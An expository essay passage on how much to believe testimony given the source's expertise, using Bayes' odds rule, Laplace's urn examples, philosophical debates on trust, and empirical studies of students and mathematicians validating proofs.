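# Weighing testimony by the testifier's expertise, and what it means for believing AI systems

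## How another's word counts as evidence

Testimony is any spoken or written assertion that someone offers to another as true, in court or out of it. People learn most of what they know about history, science and distant places this way, and even their own date of birth. David Hume thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers have long argued over what entitles people to rely on testimony, and since at least the eighteenth century mathematicians have tried to calculate how far they should. The source of an assertion, meaning whoever or whatever makes it, can be a person, an institution or an AI system, though Robin K. Hill has asked in Communications of the ACM whether a chatbot's output is testimony at all.

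If a neighbour mentions that the bridge into town is closed, most people will take the long way round without checking. If he says in the same tone that he has just seen a bear on the bridge, they will want to hear it from somebody else too. Belief can also shift when the claim stays the same and the speaker changes, as when a student and a professional mathematician announce the same theorem. A listener who cannot check the claim has little to go on except that this source made it. How strongly that supports the claim depends on how likely the source was to make it if it were true, compared with if it were false.

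### The odds rule

Suppose that a listener gives a claim some probability before anyone speaks. She can then come to hear the assertion in two ways: the claim is true and the source asserts it, or the claim is false and the source asserts it anyway. To get the probability of a true assertion, she multiplies the probability of the claim by the chance that the source would assert it if it were true. To get the probability of a false one, she multiplies the probability that the claim is false by the chance that the source would assert it all the same. Once she has heard the assertion no other possibility remains, so the odds on the claim are the one product divided by the other:

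posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with probability 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are the claim's odds before the source spoke. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would assert it if it were false. The denominator is the false-assertion rate, which is how often the source asserts a claim of this kind when it is false.

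Some invented numbers illustrate the neighbour's case. The bridge is shut one day in a hundred, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The neighbour mentions the closure on half the days when the bridge is shut, and he reports a false closure on one open day in a thousand, perhaps because he misread a sign. The likelihood ratio of his report is 0.5/0.001, or 500, which makes the posterior odds 500 to 99, a probability of about 0.83. If he were a practical joker who announced a closure on one open day in twenty, the ratio would drop to 10 and the probability to about 0.09. Even if the joker reported every real closure, the probability would be only 0.17.

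The false-assertion rate usually decides the result because it varies far more than the chance that a source would assert a truth. For a source inclined to talk, that chance probably lies between a half and 1, whereas the false-assertion rate can be 1 in 3 or 1 in 3 million. Taciturn sources are the exception, because they leave many truths unsaid. If the honest neighbour mentioned only one closure in ten, his ratio would be 100 instead of 500, and his word would make the odds of a closure about even.

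False-assertion rates in ordinary life can be very low. In an essay on how common strong evidence is, Mark Xu considers telling someone his name. He generously puts the prior odds that a person is called Mark Xu at one to a million, and guesses that the listener would afterwards bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence bears that name. If both guesses are right, his answer had a likelihood ratio of 20 million to 1. Several readers thought this calculation too quick. Marcello Herreshoff replied that such evidence can make an unlikely claim plausible far more easily than it can make a plausible claim nearly certain. In his example, if one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, inspecting a licence could not make anyone more than 99.9% confident of its holder's name. Another reader remarked that a man who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's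 first prime minister, would arouse suspicion. Jokers and impostors choose famous names more often than obscure ones, so the false-assertion rate is higher for a famous name.

### Laplace's two urns

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the same contrast two centuries earlier, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagines a witness who is known to deceive one time in ten. Someone draws a number from an urn that holds a thousand, and the witness announces that it is 79. Laplace asks how probable it is that 79 was drawn.

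In 10,000 such drawings, number 79 comes out about 10 times, and the witness truthfully reports it 9 times. Some other number comes out in the remaining 9,990, and he lies about 999 of those. Laplace assumes that the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, so each lie is equally likely to name any of the 999 numbers that did not come out. On average, only one of the 999 lies names 79. He therefore reports 79 about ten times, and nine of those reports are true. His report raises the probability of 79 from 1/1,000 to 9/10, which equals his general truthfulness.

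Now suppose the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same man reports that the white ball was drawn. Over 10,000 draws, white comes out 10 times and he reports it correctly 9 times. Black comes out 9,990 times and he lies 999 times, as before. This time every one of those lies is a report of white, because white is the only other color. He therefore reports white 1,008 times, and the probability that such a report is false is 999/1,008, or about 99%.

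| | He names number 79 | He reports the white ball |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 999 | 1 to 999 |
| Chance of the report if true | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| False-assertion rate | 1/9,990 | 1/10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8,991 | 9 |
| Posterior odds | 9 to 1 | 1 to 111 |
| Probability of the claim | 9/10 | 9/1,008, about 0.009 |

The two claims are equally improbable at the start and the witness is equally truthful, but his "79" deserves much more belief than his "white" because a false "white" is 999 times as common as a false "79". The white ball example also shows why a source's overall rate of truth is a poor guide to any one of its assertions. This man is right nine times in ten, yet his announcements of white are wrong 99 times in a hundred, because nearly all his correct reports are of black.

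Laplace concluded that a report is more likely to be false the more extraordinary the fact it reports. If one ball in a million is white, the chance that a report of drawing it is false rises to 999,999/1,000,008. Some writers had argued the opposite, on the ground that an extraordinary sight affects the eye just as an ordinary one does. Laplace counted the philosopher John Locke, who made an exception for miracles, among those who were mistaken.

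His conclusion needs some care, though, because number 79 was just as improbable as the white ball, yet the witness lost no credibility by naming it. McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness does not lose credibility by attesting to an outcome whose prior is low only because it is so specific, as in a fair lottery. Witnesses do lose credibility when they make an improbable claim that error or deceit would often produce even if it were false. Laplace says that nobody would believe a man who reported that a hundred thrown dice had all landed on the same face. Any particular sequence of a hundred throws is just as unlikely as a hundred sixes, but someone inventing a story about dice is much more likely to choose the sixes.

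The scattering of lies also explains why agreement between witnesses can count for so much. In Laplace's example, two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven, both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. If both are lying, they must have picked the same wrong number by chance, so Laplace puts the probability that the report is true at 2,079/2,080. With only two numbers in the urn, two liars always agree, and the probability falls to 21/22. The result depends on his condition that the witnesses have no secret agreement, because witnesses who have conspired, or who have all read the same newspaper, can report the same falsehood without any coincidence.

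### Competence and sincerity

So far, the witness knows what came out of the urn and sometimes lies about it, but he might also be honest and mistaken. Competence is a source's ability to tell truth from falsehood on the question at hand, and sincerity is its disposition to assert only what it believes. A failure of either produces false assertions. In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his technical treatise on probability, Laplace therefore assumes that both the witness's veracity and the chance that he is not mistaken are known.

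A witness can misperceive the ball, lie about it, or both, so with only black and white balls there are four cases. His report is true if he saw correctly and is honest, or if he saw wrongly and lies, because the lie cancels the mistake. In the other two cases it is false. If a witness misperceives the ball one time in 20 and, independently, lies one time in 20, he reports correctly in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of cases. He is therefore about as reliable as the nine-in-ten witness in the urn example, although he rarely misperceives or lies.

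Only the total enters the odds rule, but it helps to keep the parts separate because they vary with different things. Competence falls as the question gets harder, and sincerity falls as the source has more to gain. An oath does not improve a witness's eyesight, and a professional qualification does not remove a financial interest. Laplace calculated how much an interest can weaken testimony. Suppose that the witness to the thousand numbers has staked money on 79, so that when he lies he names 79 one time in nine instead of one time in 999. He still lies only one time in ten, but when he reports 79, the probability that it came out drops from 9/10 to 9/120, or 0.075. Laplace also allows for the possibility that the interest makes him certain to report 79 whenever it does come out, which raises the figure to at most 10/121, about 0.083.

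Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, separate an expert's expertise from their trustworthiness in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between variables stand for direct probabilistic influence. Both variables affect how much the expert's verdict supports a hypothesis. In two experiments, people rated how convincing they found a proposition that an expert had backed, and the ratings broadly fitted the network's predictions. This is some evidence that people already reason in roughly this way, though participants did not have to act on their ratings.

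### When the source's reliability is itself in doubt

Laplace assumes that the witness's record is known, but listeners often don't know a source's record and have to judge the source and the claim together. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) give a simple model of how to do this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, where they apply it to scientific instruments. Their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) also applies it to witnesses. In the model, a source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source asserts the claim whenever it is true and never when it is false. An unreliable source acts as a randomiser, asserting the claim with probability a whether or not it is true.

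If the claim is true, the assertion can come from a reliable source, which is certain to make it, or from an unreliable one, which makes it with probability a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can make it. Hence:

likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

If a claim has a prior probability of 0.01, the listener thinks the source is reliable with probability 0.9, and a, the probability that a guessing source asserts the claim, is 0.5, then the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. In 100,000 such encounters, the claim is true 1,000 times. The source is reliable in 900 of those and always asserts the claim. In the other 100 it is guessing and asserts the claim 50 times. The claim is false in the remaining 99,000 encounters. A reliable source never asserts it in these cases, but the source is guessing in 9,900 of them and asserts it in 4,950. The claim is true in 950 of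 the 5,900 total assertions, so belief in the claim rises from 0.01 to about 0.16. Only 900 of the assertions came from a reliable source, so belief in the source's reliability falls from 0.9 to about 0.15.

The listener now believes the claim sixteen times as much as before and trusts the source about a sixth as much. If h is the claim's prior probability, the probability that the source is reliable after the assertion is hr/(hr + (1 − r)a), which is larger than r exactly when h is larger than a. A source therefore gains credit when the claim is more probable than a guesser's chance of asserting it, and loses credit when the claim is less probable than that. In the example with a thousand numbers, the prior probability of 79 and a guesser's chance of naming it are both 1/1,000, so trust in the source stays at 0.9 while belief in the claim rises to 0.9. This agrees with McGrew's conclusion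 about lotteries.

McGrew finds that agreement between independent witnesses can restore credibility that one of them had lost. With the same illustrative numbers, if another independent source with the same r and a makes the same improbable claim, belief in the claim rises from 0.16 to about 0.78, and belief in the original source's reliability rises from 0.15 to about 0.74. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a further positive report from the same source always adds some confirmation, but here it raises belief in the claim only to 0.27. Even that increase assumes that an unreliable source guesses afresh each time; if it repeats its earlier guess, the further report adds nothing.

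Bovens and Hartmann describe their all-or-nothing notion of reliability as an idealisation, and real sources are rarely either perfect or random. The model also excludes sources that are worse than random, whose word should lower belief in what they assert. Laplace did consider such a source. When a witness who tells the truth only four times in ten names one of two numbers, that number becomes less probable than it was before he spoke. A more practical difficulty is choosing values for r and a. In *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, Hu and Ho model a listener who infers a source's expertise and intention while she works out the truth. A key prediction is that she needs some knowledge in common with the source to do this. If a stranger talks only about things she knows nothing about, she cannot tell from his assertions whether he is an expert or a fraud.

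### Whether trust has to be earned

Philosophers have long disputed how much to trust a source before any such anchor exists. Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that a source has to earn trust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the position, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and no standing reason to think it false. Belief in testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference. She hears the assertion, remembers that such assertions have turned out true before, and infers that this one probably is too. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists, such as Elizabeth Fricker, want evidence about this speaker on this occasion.

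The view is appealing because it guards against gullibility. Its critics reply that the evidence is hard to get. To confirm that Alice tells the truth, one may need Bill's word, and to confirm Bill's one may need Carly's, and so on in a circle or without end. Nobody has time to verify a fair sample of what others have told them about medicine or history. An average over all testimony would mean little anyway, since the same friends can be excellent authorities on their own taste in music and poor ones on politics. Local reductionism avoids most of these problems, because a person can visit a friend and see whether he got a puppy. But it has trouble explaining why three-year-olds seem justified in believing their parents, since they have not lived long enough to collect evidence about them. Some critics add that adults are bad at spotting falsehoods, so few could meet the standard, though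 other researchers interpret the psychological evidence differently.

Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what others tell her unless she has an undefeated reason to doubt it. The view goes back to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, and C. A. J. Coady is a prominent modern defender. Reid argued that people have a reason to treat testimony as a basic source of justification, similar to whatever reason they have for treating their senses as one. He thought God or nature has disposed human beings to tell the truth, to believe one another, and to have some sense of when not to. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, anti-reductionists also charge their opponents with granting knowledge only to those who evaluate testimony for themselves, and hold that most of what anyone knows depends on belonging to a community of knowers.

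The two camps mostly agree about familiar sources, since a good record is a positive reason to believe a source and a bad one is a reason to doubt it. They disagree about sources with no record. Suppose a traveller in a new country asks a passer-by for directions, and he tells her that her hotel is three blocks down the road. Anti-reductionists can allow her to believe him at once. Local reductionists require her to have some grounds for believing him, and Tim Kenyon argues that the context can provide them even when she knows nothing about the man himself.

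Most people intuitively side with the traveller, but other cases count against trusting testimony by default. In one, an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website makes a claim that the reader has no particular reason to doubt. In another, aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but also no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or write fiction. Opponents of anti-reductionism think it plainly irrational to believe either the blogger or the notebook. Some anti-reductionists partly address this worry by requiring the hearer to watch for signs that the testimony is unreliable.

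The odds rule doesn't favor either camp, because it needs a starting value for the source's reliability and the camps disagree about that value. Neither would fully accept this way of putting their dispute, since they argue more about justification than about degrees of belief, but it helps locate the practical difference. Suppose a trusting listener starts with r = 0.9 for an unknown source, a wary one starts with r = 0.2, and a is 0.5 for both. If the claim has even prior odds, such as which of two roads leads to the hotel, the trusting listener ends at 0.95 and sets off, while the wary one ends at 0.6 and asks again. If the claim has a prior of 0.01, they end at 0.16 and about 0.015, and neither believes it. A listener who trusts by default will still disbelieve a claim if its prior is low enough, but is more exposed to plausible falsehoods from unknown sources.

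Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Fricker has defended one on which adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told and young children do not. Another requires only that the speaker be reliable and that the hearer have enough reason for her reliance not to be irrational. That would let the traveller believe the passer-by on little evidence, but her justification would depend partly on his reliability, which she cannot check.

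## A student and a professional mathematician say the same thing

Mathematics is a good place to see what expertise adds to testimony, because mathematical claims are usually shown to be right or wrong eventually, and the people who make them differ enormously in skill. A student and a professional mathematician might each say that a statement is a theorem, that they have checked a proof and found it correct, or that they have proved a famous conjecture. A listener who cannot follow the mathematics should believe the mathematician more in every case, but how much more depends heavily on the claim.

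### "This statement is a theorem"

A theorem is a mathematical statement that has a proof. Suppose a listener sees a statement on a blackboard and thinks it equally likely to be a theorem or false, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also, for illustration, that the student calls such a statement a theorem 80% of the time when it is one and 40% of the time when it is false. For the mathematician, the rates are 95% and 1%.

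Out of 200 such statements, half of them true, the student endorses 80 true ones and 40 false ones, so his endorsement raises the listener's belief from 50% to 67%. The mathematician endorses 95 true ones and one false one, so his endorsement raises it to 99%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the mathematician endorsing fewer false statements. If the student endorsed 95 of the true statements but still endorsed 40 of the false ones, his likelihood ratio would rise only from 2 to about 2.4, while the mathematician's is 95.

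An expert's refusal to endorse a statement also carries more weight. When the listener asks, her belief falls to 25% if the student won't call the statement a theorem and to about 5% if the mathematician won't. If a statement is surprising enough, even the mathematician's endorsement can leave her unsure. With a prior of 1%, the student's endorsement raises her belief to 2% and the mathematician's raises it to 49%.

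The speakers' titles matter only as clues to these rates. A student who heard the theorem in a lecture that morning is passing on the lecturer's testimony and may be nearly as reliable as the lecturer. A number theorist talking about fluid mechanics may be little more reliable than a good student.

### "I checked this proof and it is right"

Researchers in mathematics education have watched people check proofs, so we don't need to invent the rates for this claim. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates taking a first course on writing proofs. Each student read four attempts, taken from earlier students' take-home tests, to prove that if the square of a positive integer n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3.

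Only one of the four attempts was a proof. Another was full of errors. A third went straight from n × n = 3x to "thus 3 divides n", which was the claim to be proved. The last proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is its square. On a first reading, the students judged 15 of the 32 cases correctly, or 46%, and were unsure about nine. Selden and Selden think the students would probably have done about as well by chance. By the end of the hour, they had 26 right, or 81%.

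These counts also give the likelihood ratio for a student's approval. At first, five of the eight students accepted the genuine proof, and the group accepted the flawed ones in 8 of 24 cases, for a ratio of about 1.9. By the end, all eight accepted the genuine proof and the group accepted the flawed ones in 6 of 24 cases, for a ratio of 4. If a proof has an even chance of being right, a student's approval raises that chance to 65% on a first reading and to 80% after an hour of discussion.

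The discussion seems to have caused most of the improvement. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, answered general questions about how proofs work and asked what the students thought of particular steps, but never told them whether an attempt succeeded. One student read the proof of the converse aloud and said she thought it was a proof. After more questions and thirty seconds of silence, she changed her mind because she had noticed that the argument's conclusion was about the wrong number. A listener who cannot check a proof may still get better testimony from a student by asking where each step came from.

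Asking him how carefully he checked is less useful. The students told Selden and Selden that they went step by step, read more than once and made sure that everything had support, and their accounts generally sounded thorough and competent. Yet one student spent 15 minutes on the error-filled attempt and then accepted it. A checker can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Weber (2008) reports an experiment in which 6 of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, but only 2 had a legitimate reason.

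In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) compared 18 first-year undergraduates with 12 research mathematicians at the same British university. Everyone judged six arguments, the four attempts from the earlier study and two others, while cameras in the screen recorded where they looked. Three of the six had clear mistakes. The table combines the verdicts on those three with those on the one attempt that Selden and Selden count as a genuine proof.

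| | Mathematicians | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the genuine proof | 7 of 12 (58%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Accepted a clearly flawed argument | 0 of 36 | 28 of 54 (52%) |
| Likelihood ratio of "it is right" | roughly 7 to 22 | about 1.2 |
| Belief in the proof, starting from 50% | 88% to 96% | 54% |

The mathematicians' ratio is a range because their observed false-assertion rate was zero, and dividing by zero would make their word infallible. Laplace's rule for estimating a rate from a few trials is to add one success and one failure to the count, which gives a rate of 1 in 38, or 2.6%, and a ratio of 22. A more cautious listener might use 8%, which gives a ratio of about 7, because a true rate that high would still produce no false acceptances in 36 tries about one time in twenty.

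The students were slightly more likely than the mathematicians to accept the good proof, so the mathematicians' advantage came entirely from rejecting bad ones. Total reading times did not differ significantly, so the advantage did not come from reading for longer. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason why one line follows from the last.

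Five of 12 professionals rejected an argument that Selden and Selden call a proof. Inglis and Alcock regard its validity as contestable and do not score the answers. One mathematician who rejected it complained that most of the ingredients were there but in the wrong order and without explanation. A mathematician's "it is not right" can therefore be a complaint about the writing. On these figures, hearing this verdict should lower a listener's belief that the argument is basically sound from 50% to about 30%, a much smaller change than approval produces.

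Selden and Selden had assumed that mathematicians agree almost uniformly about such things. The evidence since then is mixed. Weber showed the same four attempts to eight mathematicians, and one disagreed with the majority on one attempt while two disagreed on another. Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians split six to six on a short calculus argument. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about a purported proof in undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

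Some of these people may have missed a mistake that others saw, and a short conversation should settle those disagreements. But the split between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that they also have different standards for how much an author may leave out. Mathematicians' standards seem to agree when a proof has an ordinary form. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong consensus on the typical proofs but disagreement about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that, for such a set of five, 62% accepted the computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted the visual one, while agreement on each of the others was above 98%.

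All the arguments in the two studies that supply the likelihood ratios were short and elementary. A research paper can run to a hundred pages and use methods that few people know, and a mathematician who never accepts a flawed half-page argument will probably accept some flawed papers. So the measured ratios are best taken as a rough guide to easy cases.

### "I have proved a famous conjecture"

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. When someone announces a proof of one, the prior odds that the proof is correct also depend on the source, because the proof is only as likely to be correct as that person is to find a correct one.

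Let c be the chance that the person's attempt at a proof is correct, and suppose that people announce 95% of correct proofs. The rest of the time they have a flawed one, and they announce some fraction f of those, namely the ones whose flaws they fail to notice. Then

probability that an announced proof is correct = 0.95c / (0.95c + f(1 − c))

These numbers are again illustrative. Among a thousand specialists with c = 0.02 and f = 0.01, 20 have a correct proof and 19 of those announce it. The other 980 have a flawed proof, and about ten of them announce it too, so a specialist's announcement is right about 66% of the time. Among 100,000 students with c = 0.00001 and f = 0.05, one has a correct proof and will probably announce it, but about 5,000 others announce flawed ones. A student's announcement is therefore right about 0.02% of the time.

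A specialist is better than a student at both finding proofs and noticing flaws. Swapping only one of these abilities between them shows how much each contributes to the weight of their testimony.

| Probability that the announced proof is correct | Announces 1% of flawed proofs | Announces 5% of flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a correct proof 2% of the time | 66% | 28% |
| Finds a correct proof 0.001% of the time | 0.1% | 0.02% |

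With these numbers, the specialist's greater skill at spotting flaws multiplies the odds by 5, and greater ability to find a proof multiplies them by about 2,000. A student as careful as any professional would still be wrong 999 times in a thousand. So when an amateur claims to have proved a famous conjecture, learning that he is honest and took great care gives us little more reason to believe him. When the same student checks someone else's proof, his only disadvantage is that he is worse at spotting flaws, because the prior then depends on whoever wrote the proof.

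The specialist's 66% also depends heavily on the assumptions. If mathematicians have tried and failed to prove the conjecture for a century, a good specialist's c might be one in 10,000, and her announcement would be right about 1% of the time. If she has spent ten years on the problem and badly wants it solved, she might announce 10% of her flawed proofs instead of 1%. With c back at 0.02, that would lower the 66% to 16%.

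All of these figures concern whether the proof is correct, which is a different question from whether the conjecture is true. For example, one of the flawed arguments in Inglis and Alcock's experiment is meant to prove that infinitely many primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves) leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. This is a theorem, but the argument relies on the false claim that any number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that also does. The number 21 is a counterexample, since it leaves remainder 1 while its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it and so believed something true because of a bad proof.

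A listener may have good reason to believe a conjecture before anyone claims to have proved it. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the mathematician Gowers (2023) says he would give the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed, at least a 90% chance of being true. If the specialist above announced a proof of a conjecture with a 90% prior, belief in the conjecture would rise to about 97%, because the conjecture would probably be true even if the proof were flawed. The student's announcement would leave belief at 90%. A flawed proof doesn't show that the conjecture is false, so belief in the conjecture shouldn't fall much if either person's proof turns out to be wrong.

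The proof as written may also have a gap even though its plan still works. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians later corrected, as well as accepted ones that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. A listener who hears that "there is a problem with the proof" needs to know which kind of problem it is.

### When the listener can follow part of the argument

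So far the listener has heard only the assertion, but often she can also follow at least some of the argument. She must then decide how much the speaker's standing should still count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, has argued that it should count for very little once she fully understands the argument.

In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener called Arthur gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the boy's 10%. Both then present equally good technical cases in full, and their references check out. If Arthur can follow the cases, the geologist should now have at best a minor advantage. Equal expertise, however, does not make up for a difference in the quality of the arguments. Suppose two people argue for surprising claims about physics, one well and one badly, and each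 says he has given the best explanation he could give to anyone. The good argument should stay far ahead even after a listener learns that both speakers are physicists, or that both are clowns.

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

truth of the claim → arguments for it → the expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet good arguments tend to believe the conclusion. Someone who knows only what the expert believes has to reason backwards along both arrows, from the belief to the probable existence of good arguments and from there to the truth. But someone who already knows the arguments learns nothing more from the belief, because the belief is connected with the truth only through them:

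P(truth | arguments, expert's belief) = P(truth | arguments)

The arguments then screen off the expert's belief, meaning that the belief is irrelevant once the arguments are fully known. He compares this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night puts the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running puts it at 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate.

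Experiments suggest that mathematicians behave somewhat like this. In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) ran three experiments in which undergraduates and research mathematicians rated how persuasive they found mathematical arguments. Some saw an argument with an expert's name attached, and others saw it without one. The experts in the first experiment were Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and J. E. Littlewood, a leading analyst of the twentieth century. In some situations, both students and researchers found an argument more persuasive when it carried the expert's name. To explain their data, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose that a name matters only when the reader is already uncertain about the argument's mathematical status. This fits the diagram, since a reader who can see for herself whether an argument works has no use for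 the name.

Selden and Selden describe an ideal among mathematicians, who may believe a theorem because a well-known author asserts it but still read the proof as if the theorem were in question. In practice, mathematicians are less strict. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) gave nine mathematicians six arguments to evaluate, attributing them either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. Most of the nine accepted arguments when they thought a colleague had written them, and were more critical of the same arguments when they thought a student had.

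It can be reasonable to trust a proof more when it comes from a professional mathematician than when a student gives the same proof. Written proofs leave out steps, and the reader has to guess whether the author could have supplied them. A professional who skips a step has probably checked it or knows it is routine, while a student may not have noticed that it needed a reason. The author's identity is therefore evidence about the missing steps.

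The economist Robin Hanson raised a more general form of this point in reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience that can understand it, and that even when they seem to, they often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. If he is right, the diagram needs two boxes for arguments, one for everything that convinced the expert and one for what the listener heard. Only the first would screen off the expert's belief, so a listener who knows only the second can still learn something from that belief about the arguments she didn't hear.

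Yudkowsky conceded that this was surely true, but argued that people tend to give authority too much weight when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and that they would do better to rely more on the arguments in those cases. He made an exception for questions such as global warming, where so many observations bear on the answer that someone who tries to check them all will do worse than someone who tries to choose the right authority. Another reader doubted that people err in one direction overall, since they sometimes give authority too much attention and sometimes too little. Neither offered data on this.

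Yudkowsky also allows that a speaker's authority never becomes entirely irrelevant. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of practice. He would give a statement about probability theory slightly more credence if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, an authority on the subject, than if he made it himself. But he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and there the algebra settled the matter.

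The listener's own fallibility also limits how far an argument screens off authority. After reading a proof, she knows only that it looked right to her, and the studies above show that this can be weak evidence. If she reads as well as the undergraduates did at the end of their interviews, approving a proof should raise her confidence in it from 50% to 80%. If a mathematician whose approval has a likelihood ratio of 22 also approves it, and makes mistakes independently of her, she can raise her confidence to 99%. A reader who never erred would already be certain, so the mathematician's approval would add nothing.

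Professional mathematicians are in the same position when they read outside their specialities. *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* describes a study in which Weber and Mejía-Ramos interviewed 17 research mathematicians and found three general strategies for reading a proof. One was to rely on the authority of others who had read it, such as journal reviewers. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly convinced on authority, and sometimes remain less than fully convinced by a proof they have read themselves.

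### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A listener who has her own view of a question and then learns what an expert thinks could weigh the two views together or set hers aside. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when the listener recognises the expert as an authority on the question, the fact that the authority believes something should replace her other reasons for and against it. Zagzebski takes the idea from Joseph Raz, who held that the directives of a legitimate political authority replace the reasons people would otherwise weigh for themselves. The replacement makes sense when the listener judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out herself.

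Jennifer Lackey thinks that setting aside one's own reasons and deferring to experts gives them too much power. A listener who does this has no way to notice when an expert has made an outrageous mistake or is abusing her trust. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence the listener adds to everything else she knows.

Suppose an expert is right about a certain kind of yes-or-no question 95% of the time and a listener 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and neither answer is more likely in advance. If the listener replaces her view with the expert's, she will be right 95% of the time. If she combines the two views and weighs them correctly, she will still be right 95% of the time, because odds of 19 to 1 outweigh odds of 3 to 2 and she will always side with the expert. But combining them also shows her which of her beliefs are less certain, since she can be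 about 97% confident when she and the expert agree and only 93% when they disagree.

Adding is therefore slightly better for someone who knows her own limits, but people often overrate themselves. If this listener believes she is right 98% of the time, she will overrule the expert whenever they disagree, and her accuracy will drop to the 60% she would have had alone. I think this is the best reason for Zagzebski's policy, since someone who replaces her reasons with the expert's never has to estimate how good her own judgement is on each question.

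Lackey's worry is clearest when the listener knows something decisive. Suppose a professor tells a class that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. A student tries 21 and finds only 3 and 7. The professor is far more reliable than she is about number theory in general, and if his word replaced her reasons, she would have to discard the counterexample. That would be absurd, because anyone can check that 3 × 7 = 21. Defenders of replacement can answer that her reasons still count when she decides whether to treat him as an authority, and that he loses that status on this question by making an obvious error. But then she is still using her own reasons about the claim to decide whether to believe it, which is most of what Lackey wants.

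The odds rule has the form of Lackey's view, since the listener's other reasons go into the prior odds and the expert's assertion multiplies those odds. It also explains how an incredible assertion can lower her trust in the source, which could not happen if she had already set her reasons aside. But the expert's verdict should replace her reasons if he has heard all of them and weighed them correctly, because his verdict already reflects them and she would otherwise count them twice. The verdict then makes her arguments irrelevant, which is screening off in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's. A patient who has told her doctor every symptom is often in this position, but the student with the number 21 is not, because she knows something her professor has overlooked.

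### What a probability for a theorem means

These calculations all give mathematical claims probabilities such as 50% or 66%, which the usual theory of probability seems to forbid. Its axioms require every logical truth to have probability 1. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would therefore already know every theorem that follows from the mathematical axioms she accepts, however long the proof, and could learn nothing about mathematics from testimony. Real people have to work theorems out, which takes effort they often can't spare, so in the meantime they talk about what is "probably true".

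Gowers asks what they can mean by it, given that a particular statement is either true or false. He begins with a tossed coin covered by a hand. The coin has already landed, but it still makes sense to say that the chance of heads is a half. Some mathematical statements are like this. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2 to the power 1,200, added 1,000,000, and asked whether the result was prime. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so he gave it a 7% chance before he looked. The number was 1,006,441, which is prime. The 7% was still a reasonable judgement, because it described how often numbers chosen this arbitrarily are prime.

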